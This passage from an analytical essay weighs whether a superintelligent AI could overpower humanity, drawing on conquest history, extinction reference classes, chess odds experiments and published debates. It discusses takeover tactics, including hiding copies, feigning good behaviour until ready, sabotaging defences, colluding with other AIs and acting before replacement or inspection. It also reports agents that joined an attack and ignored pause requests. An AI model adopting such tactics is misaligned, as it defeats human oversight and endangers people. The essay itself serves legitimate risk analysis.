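The history complicates the comparison, because the conquistadors also had help from local allies, disease and a civil war. Cortés had 600 men of his own, but most of the soldiers on his side came from Tlaxcala and other peoples who had their own quarrels with the Aztecs. Spain later asserted its authority over these allies too. Smallpox, brought by the Spaniards, killed thousands in Tenochtitlán before the city fell. Another chapter of the textbook, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, ranks this epidemic equally with military resources and strategy as a cause of the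 victory. In Peru, an epidemic that was probably smallpox killed the emperor and his heir several years before Pizarro captured Atahualpa. Atahualpa and another of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war, which was only just ending when Pizarro arrived.

A defender of the comparison can answer that disease does not fully explain the conquests. If the Aztecs and Incas outnumbered the Spaniards by 10,000 to one, an epidemic that killed 90 percent of them would still have left a ratio of 1,000 to one. This calculation assumes that a society's power falls in proportion to its population. But an empire may lose far more than 90 percent of its power if its commanders are dead, its soldiers are nursing their families and nobody is bringing in the harvest. Much of the disagreement about these cases depends on this assumption, which historians could test against other societies that suffered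 epidemics on the same scale.

Albuquerque had no comparable help from disease, which makes him the best of the three examples. But he achieved less, since he took ports, which he could attack from the sea with ships and guns, and did not conquer the empires inland.

Africa offers a rough check, because disease there worked against the invaders. Europeans had ships and guns on the African coast for centuries, but malaria and other illnesses killed large numbers of them, and they conquered most of the interior only in the late 19th century. By then they had quinine to treat malaria, as well as steamboats and machine guns. So a lead in weapons was not always enough by itself. But if disease was the main thing keeping Europeans out, the African case doesn't show that the lead would have failed against African armies.

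All three of the original cases are successes, but other expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and four of them survived. The successes show that a small force can sometimes win, but we would have to count the failures too to know how often.

Divided opponents are the conquerors' advantage that an AI would most clearly share. Governments and companies already compete with one another, and an AI could offer to help one of them. It would also be immune to every human disease, but it would have to obtain or make a pathogen, whereas the Spaniards spread smallpox without planning to. It might not have a safe base. Cortés kept receiving men and supplies by ship from Cuba and Spain, which the Aztecs could not attack. An AI would run on computers in its opponents' territory, so it would have to hide copies of itself or persuade someone to protect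 them.

Cortés and Pizarro also wanted subjects who would pay tribute and work in the mines, and Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies expected to be better off once the Aztecs had lost. An AI that intended to kill everyone would have to hide this from its human allies. *Precedents for the unprecedented* (2026) compares a superintelligence to the Normans, who won the Battle of Hastings in 1066 with a few thousand troops. They then reorganised landholding, law and the church in England so that power ran through their own networks. The native elite lost control of the country, but most of the English population survived. The conquests are therefore better precedents for a takeover than for extinction.

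### The cavalry regiment of 1825

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to an opponent with a much larger lead than Cortés had. Kraus quotes their claim that a war between humanity and a superintelligence would be like "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing the firepower of a modern military. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* suggests that a lead of much less than two centuries would be enough. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition did not greatly outnumber it. The coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology proved decisive.

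Technology produces the result in both cases. A cavalry officer of 1825 had the same kind of brain as a tank commander today, so the tank commander doesn't win by being more intelligent. The comparison shows that a big enough lead in weapons can defeat a brave and disciplined opponent, which few sceptics would deny, but it leaves open whether an AI could get such a lead. The modern army depends on two centuries of research and on many factories, refineries and supply lines. A modern general who went back to 1825 alone would know a lot about tanks but have no way to build one, and the cavalry could arrest him. The cavalry comparison relies on a separate argument by Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence could develop new technology very quickly.

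Better weapons don't always win wars. The United States had them in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still lost. But it was trying to leave a friendly government behind, which required the cooperation of much of the population. An agent that only wanted people dead would not need their cooperation, so these defeats are less reassuring than they seem.

### Gifted individuals

Sceptics instead compare such an agent with very intelligent people. In Understanding AI, Lee points out that the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who worked on the atomic bomb, and Turing, who helped to break German codes, did much to win the Second World War but gained no significant political power. Their ideas were useful only because governments could enrich uranium and intercept enemy messages on a huge scale, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge.

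Fermi and Turing do not seem to have wanted political power, so they are weak evidence about whether they could have got it. Szilard did try to influence events. In 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Einstein, that warned Roosevelt an atomic bomb might be possible and helped to start the American research. In July 1945 he organised a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making the terms of surrender public. About 70 scientists signed it, but it never reached Truman. Szilard's influence depended on the government being receptive, and by July 1945 it had already made up its mind.

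Grace notes that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 percent of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She adds that elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than average, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace takes this as evidence that money, allies and social standing matter at least as much as intelligence.

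The usual reply is that humans are too similar in intelligence for these comparisons to tell us much. If every lorry weighed between 20 and 21 tonnes, weight would hardly affect which of two lorries was damaged more in a collision, but it would still matter a great deal in a collision between a lorry and a bicycle. Grace doubts that the gap between people is so small, since in some skills, such as chess, the best people are very far ahead of the worst. But Fermi shared other limits with his colleagues that an AI would not have, such as thinking at human speed, needing sleep and being only one person.

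This reply weakens the sceptics' evidence without providing any for their opponents. If the differences between people are too small to reveal what a vastly greater intelligence could do, then the achievements of clever people can't show that it could destroy humanity either. The reply also doesn't answer Lee's point about resources, because somebody would still have had to enrich the uranium even if a far greater mind than Fermi's had designed the bomb.

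### Reference classes

One way to make comparisons less selective is to count the outcomes across a whole set of cases, which forecasters call a reference class. The share of cases that ended a certain way gives a prior probability, a starting estimate that the forecaster adjusts for whatever is special about the new case. For example, someone opening a restaurant might start from the share of new restaurants that close within five years.

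Freitas-Groff applies this method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. He collects figures for several reference classes and asks what each would imply about the chance that a superhuman AGI causes human extinction by 2070. He gives the most weight to species that were much more capable than those already around them, followed by other known threats to humanity. The table shows his figures over fifty years.

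| Reference class | Outcome counted | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Another species dies out | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinction | 0.61 to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.06% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |

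The two averages differ so much because the figures within a class vary widely. The arithmetic mean of 10 percent and 0.001 percent is about 5 percent, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is only 0.1 percent. The choice of class matters even more, since the arithmetic mean for newly capable species is more than a thousand times that for known threats. Freitas-Groff thinks the figures for known threats are probably too low for AGI, because killing every last person is hard to do by accident, but an agent could do it on purpose.

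Even when the comparison is limited to species, the estimate depends on which species are included. One of Freitas-Groff's calculations starts from the 50 percent of megafauna species that died out after humans arrived. If the reference class contains only humans, the estimate is 50 percent. It falls to 6.25 percent if the class contains all eight species of great ape, because he knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, and to 0.11 percent if it contains all 450 or so species of primate. Choosing between these estimates means deciding whether a superhuman AGI would be more like a human or more like an average primate, a question that also came up with Carlsmith's remark about chimpanzees and mice.

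The figures for inventions have a different weakness. No invention has ever caused human extinction, and nobody would be alive to record it if one had, so Freitas-Groff has to assume how likely such an extinction was before considering the record. He uses a standard assumption, the Beta(½, ½) distribution. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, it gives the next invention a ½ ÷ (*n* + 1) probability of causing one. For 81 inventions this is 0.61 percent, which matches the lowest figure in that row of the table. Another standard assumption, that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset, gives 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or about 1.2 percent, which is double the first estimate with no new evidence.

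Freitas-Groff gets a prior probability of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes, with averages of about 0.03 to 4 percent. He calls the exercise rough and encourages readers to adjust the numbers. He still concludes that concern about AGI need not depend on multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes, and that most of the classes don't support a better-than-even chance of doom. Both conclusions seem reasonable, but the range is too wide to resolve much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

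He also estimates the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control, using figures such as the proportion of land that humans use and the share of assets that governments and companies hold. These estimates run from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent, far higher than his estimates for extinction. They also cover AGI that uses the resources in ways that benefit people, so they are not estimates of disempowerment.

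## What chess shows about skill against greater resources

Chess is the comparison people use most often when they argue about AI and power, and the only one backed by measurements. Players can remove some of one side's pieces, play many games and count the results, whereas nobody can rerun the conquest of Mexico without Cortés's cannon.

### Ratings and odds

The Elo system gives each player a number that rises with good results and falls with bad ones. A chess master has about 2,200 points, the title of grandmaster requires 2,500, and the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. If a player is rated D points below the opponent, the player's expected score per game is

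E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect ½ each. A player 400 points behind expects 1/11, or about 9 percent, and each further 400 points makes the odds ten times worse.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal puts his own rating at about 1,100 and that of Stockfish 14, a leading chess program (or "engine"), at 3,549. The difference, D, is 2,449, and 10^(D/400) is about 1.3 million, so he could expect roughly one point in 1.3 million games. The formula is crude over such a wide gap, and titotal thinks his real chances were worse. An expected score also differs from a chance of winning because draws count as half a point. If the formula gives the world's best human one point in a hundred games against an engine, that point will probably come from two draws.

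Players of very different strength can make a game more even by playing at "odds", where the stronger player starts without some pieces. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full set without the king is worth 39. At queen odds, the stronger player starts without a queen and has 30 points against 39.

### An amateur against Stockfish

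titotal wanted to know how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up before he could beat it. At queen odds he won nine games out of ten. With Stockfish missing both bishops he won two out of four. At rook odds he lost about 20 games in a row before he managed a draw, and needed about 30 more to get his first win, a success rate of around 2 percent. Four games are too few to establish that the two-bishop match was even, but the queen result is clear. A 90 percent score is what a player rated about 3,900 would expect against Stockfish, so the extra queen was worth some 2,800 rating points to him.

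He avoided big mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever he could. If each side loses its bishops and knights, 39 points against 30 becomes 27 against 18, and his lead grows from 30 percent to 50 percent. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

titotal found rook odds far harder than two-bishop odds, although a rook is usually counted as worth only one point less than two bishops. The extra rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, so until then he was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces. By the time he could use the rook, he had usually lost most of his lead. A resource is worth less if its owner cannot use it in time, and the same would apply to an army that needed months to mobilise.

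Extra resources also help people less when they don't know how to use them. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has played many odds games, as saying that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to a player rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. When titotal was a child, his father often beat him while playing without a queen, because titotal kept giving pieces away.

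Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a highly capable AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He argued that the details of the fight don't matter because the amateur can't expect to win. titotal replied that he can beat the chess engine Stockfish as long as he has an extra queen. He concluded that a large enough imbalance makes the task too hard for any intelligence, though he added that his games are very weak evidence of how large the imbalance would have to be outside chess.

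### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this test because it chooses moves on the assumption that the other player will always find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses under that assumption, so it does not favor moves that might confuse an amateur. Several commenters made this objection in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the discussion under another copy of the post. One pointed out that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest grandmasters, had once given up his queen in every game of an online series and still reached a rating of 2,500 on Chess.com.

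Lichess, the free website that hosts most of the games described below, illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks at random cannot be exploited, but also gains no advantage over an opponent who always picks rock. Switching to paper beats that opponent, but risks losing if the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

Volunteers working on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, set out to build a program that would take this kind of risk. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume that its opponent is weaker. Then they retrained its neural network for odds games. Kaufman and a fellow contributor explain in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the volunteers generated between 100,000 and 500,000 games in which Leela always played with a piece missing, against networks that imitate humans. From these games, the new network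 learned both how to play from behind and which moves people tend to miss.

In February 2025 the volunteers added a third change, "search contempt". An engine that examines a trap for long enough normally finds the reply that defeats it and abandons the trap. Search contempt keeps the predicted human replies fixed, so further calculation doesn't make the imagined human a better player. *Search-contempt* (2025), the paper on the method, credits the volunteers' work on odds chess with inspiring it. The engine also avoids even exchanges, for the same reason that titotal sought them. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

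The results improved quickly. In March 2024, Leela without the retraining lost 7–3 to grandmaster David Navara in fast games at knight odds, according to *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a report by the Vietnamese news site VnExpress. That autumn, the retrained version won 14 games, drew two and lost two against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). An older engine, Komodo Dragon, had won only three of 21 such games against grandmasters.

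In spring 2025 Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, played 16 blitz games against LeelaKnightOdds, with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. He lost 14–2. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* notes that other players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4 percent in 80 games against the same version. He later lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, although he had expected the larger handicap to help him more.

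Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that the volunteers had introduced the queen-odds version as a challenge for lower-rated players. By the end of 2025, a human needed to be close to international master level to break even with it at blitz. titotal, whose Lichess blitz rating was 1,200, would have had very little chance at that speed. His results are therefore evidence about Stockfish, and much weaker evidence about what skill can do without a queen.

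### More time for the human

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that such fast games prove little, because people make silly mistakes when they have only a few minutes. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that long games are harder to organise and give more opportunity for undetected cheating. But he agreed that the engine does several hundred rating points worse in them.

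Even one extra second per move helps strong human players against an engine that starts with less material. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight. At three minutes per game, Leela scored over 86 percent against strong players in the first 300 games. Kaufman then added a second per move, and the engine's performance fell by more than 100 points. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the next best player lost 32–25 and that nobody else came close.

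Results are very different in classical games, which last for hours. In January 2025 the 60-year-old grandmaster Joel Benjamin, rated 2,473, beat Leela 4.5–3.5 at knight odds. Benjamin had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved almost instantly (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025).

A larger test followed on 29 November 2025, when players at a Jerusalem chess club played the improved engine with 90 minutes each and prize money at stake. In 31 games at rook odds against opponents with an average rating of 2,166, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five, a score of 71 percent. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a lead of 155 points, so Leela played like someone rated 2,321 who had all their pieces. In blitz games at the same odds, mostly against much stronger opponents, its performance rating was nearly 600 points higher. Every human who won a rook-odds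 game in Jerusalem did so with at least 97 percent accuracy, by Lichess's measure of move quality.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* estimates that a grandmaster rated about 2,600 would be evenly matched with Leela in a classical match if Leela gave knight odds. This is an expert guess, because only two of the games in Jerusalem were at knight odds (Leela won both).

These comparisons all give extra time only to the human. Leela kept moving at blitz speed, and in Jerusalem it played up to a dozen games at once on one home computer. Longer thinking time might recover some of its lost performance, though the volunteers have found that long searches tend to make the engine reject tricky moves it would otherwise play.

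### How much material skill can replace

Skill can make up for some missing material in chess, and better training has increased how much. There is a limit, because a lone king can't checkmate anyone. In practice, overcoming a large deficit also depends on the opponent making mistakes. If the chess engine Leela starts without its queen and its opponent starts without a knight, the opponent wins with good play, and a human who secretly consulted an ordinary engine would seldom make the mistakes Leela needs.

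Even the retrained engine can lose when its handicap is very large. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on Lichess, had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life. They beat Leela after about nine attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. The analysis also suggests that Leela could improve, for instance by studying each opponent's past games to learn which mistakes that person tends to make.

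titotal was right that Miles's rule, that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent, is too strong. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws a similar lesson from chess, that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". But anyone who had used titotal's games to estimate how many extra pieces a human needs to be safe would have been badly wrong within two years. A system's failure at a task it wasn't trained for is weak evidence about how well a system trained for that task would do.

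Stockfish and Leela are about equally strong in normal chess, but they differ enormously in how well they play without a queen. If a chess rating can't predict how two engines will cope with a handicap, a single measure of intelligence is unlikely to predict how an AI would cope with being short of money, machines and allies.

### Winning with blind spots

A chess engine can be far better than any human overall and still misjudge positions that a beginner understands. The standard example is a fortress, in which the side with fewer pieces has sealed off every way in. The other side can't make progress, so the game is a draw, but Stockfish may evaluate the position as winning for that side because it has more pieces. The engine's developers have mostly left this flaw alone because fortresses are rare and fixing it hasn't strengthened the engine enough to justify the added complexity. *Stockfish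 is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that an AI might likewise take over the world while remaining worse than people at some tasks.

The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Leela gave up its queen to reach a fortress that Stockfish had not recognised. Leela drew the game, but Stockfish won the match.

The argument is persuasive against anyone who points to an AI's silly mistakes as proof that it can't be dangerous. It is weaker if the opponent can choose when the blind spot matters. Benjamin won his first two games by blocking the centre with pawns, a type of position that engines have long handled badly. In the thread that Kaufman started about Nakamura's matches, an amateur rated 2,082 on Lichess reports drawing five of 14 blitz games against Leela at rook odds. He locked the position and then moved his king back and forth. He lost the other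 nine, but his score of 18 percent was still far better than the Elo formula would suggest for someone roughly 900 points below the break-even level. (Leela's willingness to repeat moves when it is behind probably helped him.)

A draw would be enough for people who only want to survive. But they would have to find the blind spot in time, whereas the amateur could lose and try again.

### Where chess differs from the world

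Chess leaves out much of what would matter in a real conflict.

| In chess | In a conflict between an AI and humanity | Whom the difference favours |
|---|---|---|
| Both players see the whole board | Each side can hide what it has | Mostly the AI, although it can't work out facts that it has no way to observe |
| Both players know the game has started | An AI could behave well until it was ready | The AI |
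| The players take turns | A fast AI need not wait for people to respond | The AI |
| Nobody can invent a new piece | Either side can develop new technology | The AI, if it does research faster |
| Pieces never change sides | People and other AI systems can | Either |
| The rules are fixed | Either side can change or break them | Either |
| The sides start equal, or nearly so | Humanity starts with almost all the resources | Humanity |
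| Players can practise and have rematches | A failed attempt would alert everyone | Mostly humanity |

titotal accepts that secrecy, betrayal and new technology would favour the more intelligent side. His case for human victory depends on people discovering a rogue AI early, while it still needs them for electricity and computers. Several commenters reply that a clever AI would not start a fight in that position. They are probably right about an AI that can choose its moment, but an AI may not have that choice if its owners are about to replace it or an inspection is about to expose it.

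The effect of being able to change the rules is harder to judge. During the Second World War, Germany forged British banknotes in Operation Bernhard. One commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* thinks a more ruthless version could have wrecked the monetary system, and that other human institutions are just as fragile. Another replies that the government could have used bank and tax records to restore people's earlier balances and then issued safer notes. Unlike chess players, people can change the rules once they notice an attack, but they have to notice it while their institutions still work.

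Commenters also disagree about whether skill matters more in a bigger game. In noughts and crosses, any competent adult can draw against any opponent, because there is so little to work out. Chess has more room for skill, and the world has far more than chess. One commenter expects that humans play this larger game like a four-year-old who keeps forgetting the rules. If so, Kaufman's remark about eight-year-olds applies, and humanity's huge lead in resources may help much less than it seems to. Another replies, much as Lee does, that the world is hard to predict, so greater intelligence might not decide a one-off struggle.

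Humanity's starting advantage in resources over an AI is larger than the advantage in any odds game, where even an extra queen is only 30 percent more material. Leela became good at odds chess by playing hundreds of thousands of practice games against networks trained on records of human games to imitate people. An AI planning a takeover could rehearse in simulation, but it would need an equally good model of how governments, armies and companies respond to such an attempt, and it would have no past attempts by an AI to learn from.

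## Whether one agent would face humanity alone

In the general claim, a single agent faces all of humanity. A chess engine plays alone, but an AI system is software that its owner can copy thousands of times, and several companies may own systems of similar strength. Some of those systems might fight on humanity's side or join the attack.

### What counts as one agent

Copies of a model with the same weights can be opponents, as when a chess engine plays against itself. So a million copies of the same model are not necessarily one agent just because they share weights.

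Counting goals avoids this problem, but the count depends on whether each copy's goal refers to itself. If a thousand copies all want a certain company to prosper, they share one goal. But if each wants to pass its own test, they have a thousand goals, even though the same words describe each one, and some copies might gain by letting others fail.

People also count an army or a company as one actor, although its members have different brains and private ambitions. This way of counting matters most for the general claim, because humanity's chances depend on how many systems act together against people and whether any capable system helps people. It is also the least stable, since a group can cooperate on one project and disagree over the next.

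Before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had meant its agents to work in isolation from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The agents ran on several models, so they did not all have the same weights, and each had its own task to pass. They still came close to being one agent in the way an army is. But the group was not perfectly unified, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), since agents disrupted one another's work and some ignored requests to pause.

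The agents came and went over several days, so the 58 percent doesn't measure how willing they were to take part. Wijk and colleagues estimate that at the height of the attack, the vast majority of the agents then in contact with one another were involved. So a large group of AI systems can act together even if no one built them as a single mind or told them to cooperate. But all the models belonged to one company, so the incident is much weaker evidence about what systems from rival companies would do.

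### The case for a single winner

Yudkowsky has long expected a fast and local jump in AI capability, one that would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades and happen in a single project that would leave the rest of the world behind. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed this in a long blog exchange with him in late 2008. They debated again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people built on one another's inventions over decades or centuries.

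*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and opens with Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool. The company owns tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

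The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few people understood so early where computing was going. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

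Yudkowsky replied that human brains did take over the world, and that Engelbart failed because his project lacked what those brains had. He emphasized how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. A better computer mouse helps an engineer work faster but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves AI changes the system doing the research. Hanson did not see why this would give AIs a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

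Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what makes a winner's lead grow or shrink. A lead tends to grow if past wins help a competitor win again, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the first to arrive can easily seize something and then defend it. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that takes over poorly defended computers and keeps other AIs out. A lead tends to shrink if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they buy parts from one another. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced much less lopsided results than the origin of life because information leaked more easily. At the origin of life, one form seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals. Both men had to rely on limited evidence, four or five transitions over billions of years.

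How much a head start matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose that two projects double their capability every *T* months, on some agreed scale, and that one is *L* months behind the other. The leader is then always

2^(*L*/*T*)

times as capable. With a lag of three months and a doubling time of a year, the leader is only 19 percent ahead. If capability doubles twice a month, the same three months make the leader 64 times as capable. Companies that are close rivals today could therefore stop being close without anyone falling further behind on the calendar. The formula assumes that both projects grow at the same rate, so it leaves out Yudkowsky's feedback, which would widen the gap, and Hanson's leaks, which would narrow it.

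### Humans with the second-best AI

In Understanding AI, Lee suggests that people could use other AIs to resist one that attempted a takeover, much as an amateur can avoid losing badly to a chess engine by playing the moves another copy recommends. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly more intelligent than the cleverest people, and rival laboratories to catch up within months. So he asks whether the best AI would become dramatically smarter than humans advised by the second-best. He adds that developers can already change a model's behaviour through its instructions or further training, so if one copy went rogue, they could probably make others that would help to stop it.

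This is a better comparison than eight billion unaided people against a machine, but it assumes that the second-best AI gives honest advice. If a model's training has left it with a hidden goal, its copies will have the same goal, and new instructions may change only the goal they appear to have. A chess player also finds out within an hour whether the advice was good, whereas a government that asked one AI whether another was plotting against it might have no comparable way to check the answer.

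### Buterin's challenge to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more detailed version of Lee's argument in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races against a Chinese rival and builds superintelligent systems that only seem loyal. A system called Consensus-1 ends up in control of the world and kills everyone in 2030. In July 2025, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it passage by passage, and several other researchers joined the discussion.

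Buterin expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but he accepts its forecast up to the takeover for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet even the ending where everyone dies includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit protective equipment in buildings by then.

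He thinks that cleaner air, early detection and stronger immunity would keep the scenario's biological weapon from killing nearly everyone. He also thinks that hacking favours the defender in the long run. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finding program would have a great advantage, but once such programs are widely available, developers can find the same bugs before they release their software. Some flaws would survive, because people are often unclear about what they want a program to do, and because nobody pays to perfect unimportant software. He doesn't think either exception covers the systems that keep people alive. To protect people against persuasion, he wants them to have AI advisers that are loyal to them and only slightly less capable than the persuader. If time is short, he would give these advisers to politicians, civil servants and programmers first.

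These defences would work only if Consensus-1 did not already run every police force and army, could not disable everyone's protection at once, and could not talk people out of defending themselves. Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose, though he doesn't promise that humans would win outright.

Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. If defences reliably kept pace with dangers, he suggested, such an AI should have existed before the problem did. This is a fair objection to expecting defences to appear by themselves, but Buterin proposes that people should work to build them.

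Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and said the real outcome would probably be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single decisive strike. But his main reply was that misaligned AIs would be doing the preparing. In the scenario, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The leading systems are all misaligned, and they use their lead to absorb rival companies or drive them out of business. The world would then depend on these systems for its filters, secure software and advisers, so they could sabotage whichever defences threatened their plans and make a show of building the rest.

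Kokotajlo also thought that defence alone would not win the war. France might protect its power grid from hackers and still face a robot army built by the world's two largest economies. He wrote that the AIs would then be "the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards". Unlike a chess player who gives odds and must make up for missing pieces with skill, the AI in *AI 2027* also has more resources than its opponents, because a government and a company that trust it have provided them.

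### Whether six months is a long lead

Kokotajlo thought a friendly superintelligence six months behind the misaligned ones would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an aligned system, and he expected the extra work of alignment to put that company more than three months behind.

Tom Davidson, who researches AI takeover, replied that a takeover and the spread of physical infrastructure would both take years, so a delay of six months "seems fine". On this view, even one laboratory solving alignment would help a great deal, which Davidson took as a reason not to merge every company into a single project.

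The formula for leads suggests that whether he is right depends on how fast the stock of robots and factories doubles. If it doubles once a year, an AI with a six-month lead has about 1.4 times as many as its rival. If it doubles every six weeks, the same lead gives it about 20 times as many. Damon Binder's work on solar power suggests that six-week doubling might be possible for one simple technology. Davidson's reply also matters less if the AI can attack before building much. But an AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to wait.

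The two also disagreed about whether an AI could secretly do bad work on defences. Davidson proposed asking it for the 50 most promising ideas and having human experts make their own list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, its developers would have reason to suspect it and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo compared this to the public's relationship with OpenAI. Outside experts could list ten reforms that would limit the company's power, and OpenAI might have adopted none of them, but people would not agree that this proved bad intentions.

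Lukas Finnveden, another researcher on AI risk, pointed out that the outcome depends on who is asking for change. A few charities might fail to change OpenAI, while most of civil society and the American government together could probably succeed. Staff who control an AI are more like the second group, provided they all want the same thing. Kokotajlo accepted this and explained that he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who did not. So they disagreed partly about whether leaders would be suspicious, which depends on the company as well as on how clever the AI is.

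### Collusion among AI systems

A multipolar world, in which several AI systems or groups have comparable power, is safer only if some of them take humanity's side. Finnveden thought it likely that several misaligned superintelligences would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils if there were no aligned one to oppose them. He saw some value in governments buying AI from several companies so that no single system ran the whole army. But if every company's system were misaligned, the army's units could still end up on the same side.

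Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that one AI might do better by betraying the others. Suppose three AIs plan to split the world's resources equally and give their plot a 90 percent chance of success. Each can expect 30 percent of the resources. If people offer an informer 80 percent, and it thinks there is an even chance that they will win and keep their word, it can expect 40 percent. An offer of 10 percent would be worth only 5 percent, so the AI would stay with the plot. But an AI with modest wants might be satisfied with a small share, and would then care mainly about which side was more likely to deliver it.

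Thane Ruthenis objected that people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was keeping its side, and that any tools it gave them for checking would be rigged. Davidson thought humans had some advantages as partners. They can make promises through courts that they intend to preserve, while a conspirator who is lying to humanity gives its fellow conspirators reason to doubt its word. He compared such conspirators to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning.

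Finnveden favoured offering deals but did not expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. He thought there was a less than 50 percent chance that people would make a generous offer, even if it would work. He also expected the AIs to make sure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover and none had to rely on trust. Once AIs were capable enough, people would probably be unable to tell which accusations were true. Davidson replied that some evidence might be plain enough for anyone to understand, such as evidence that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its owner's computers. But he accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent at making deals, and that humans might not.

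A conspiracy among AIs should be harder to keep secret the more AIs it includes. If ten AIs each have an independent 95 percent chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them do is only about 60 percent. But these chances may not be independent. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that even if there were hundreds or thousands of leading companies, they would all train AI with similar methods and data. Their systems might then all stay silent, or all refuse to join, for the same reason. A rival's AI is therefore a more useful safeguard if its makers trained it differently.

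### Danger without a dominant agent

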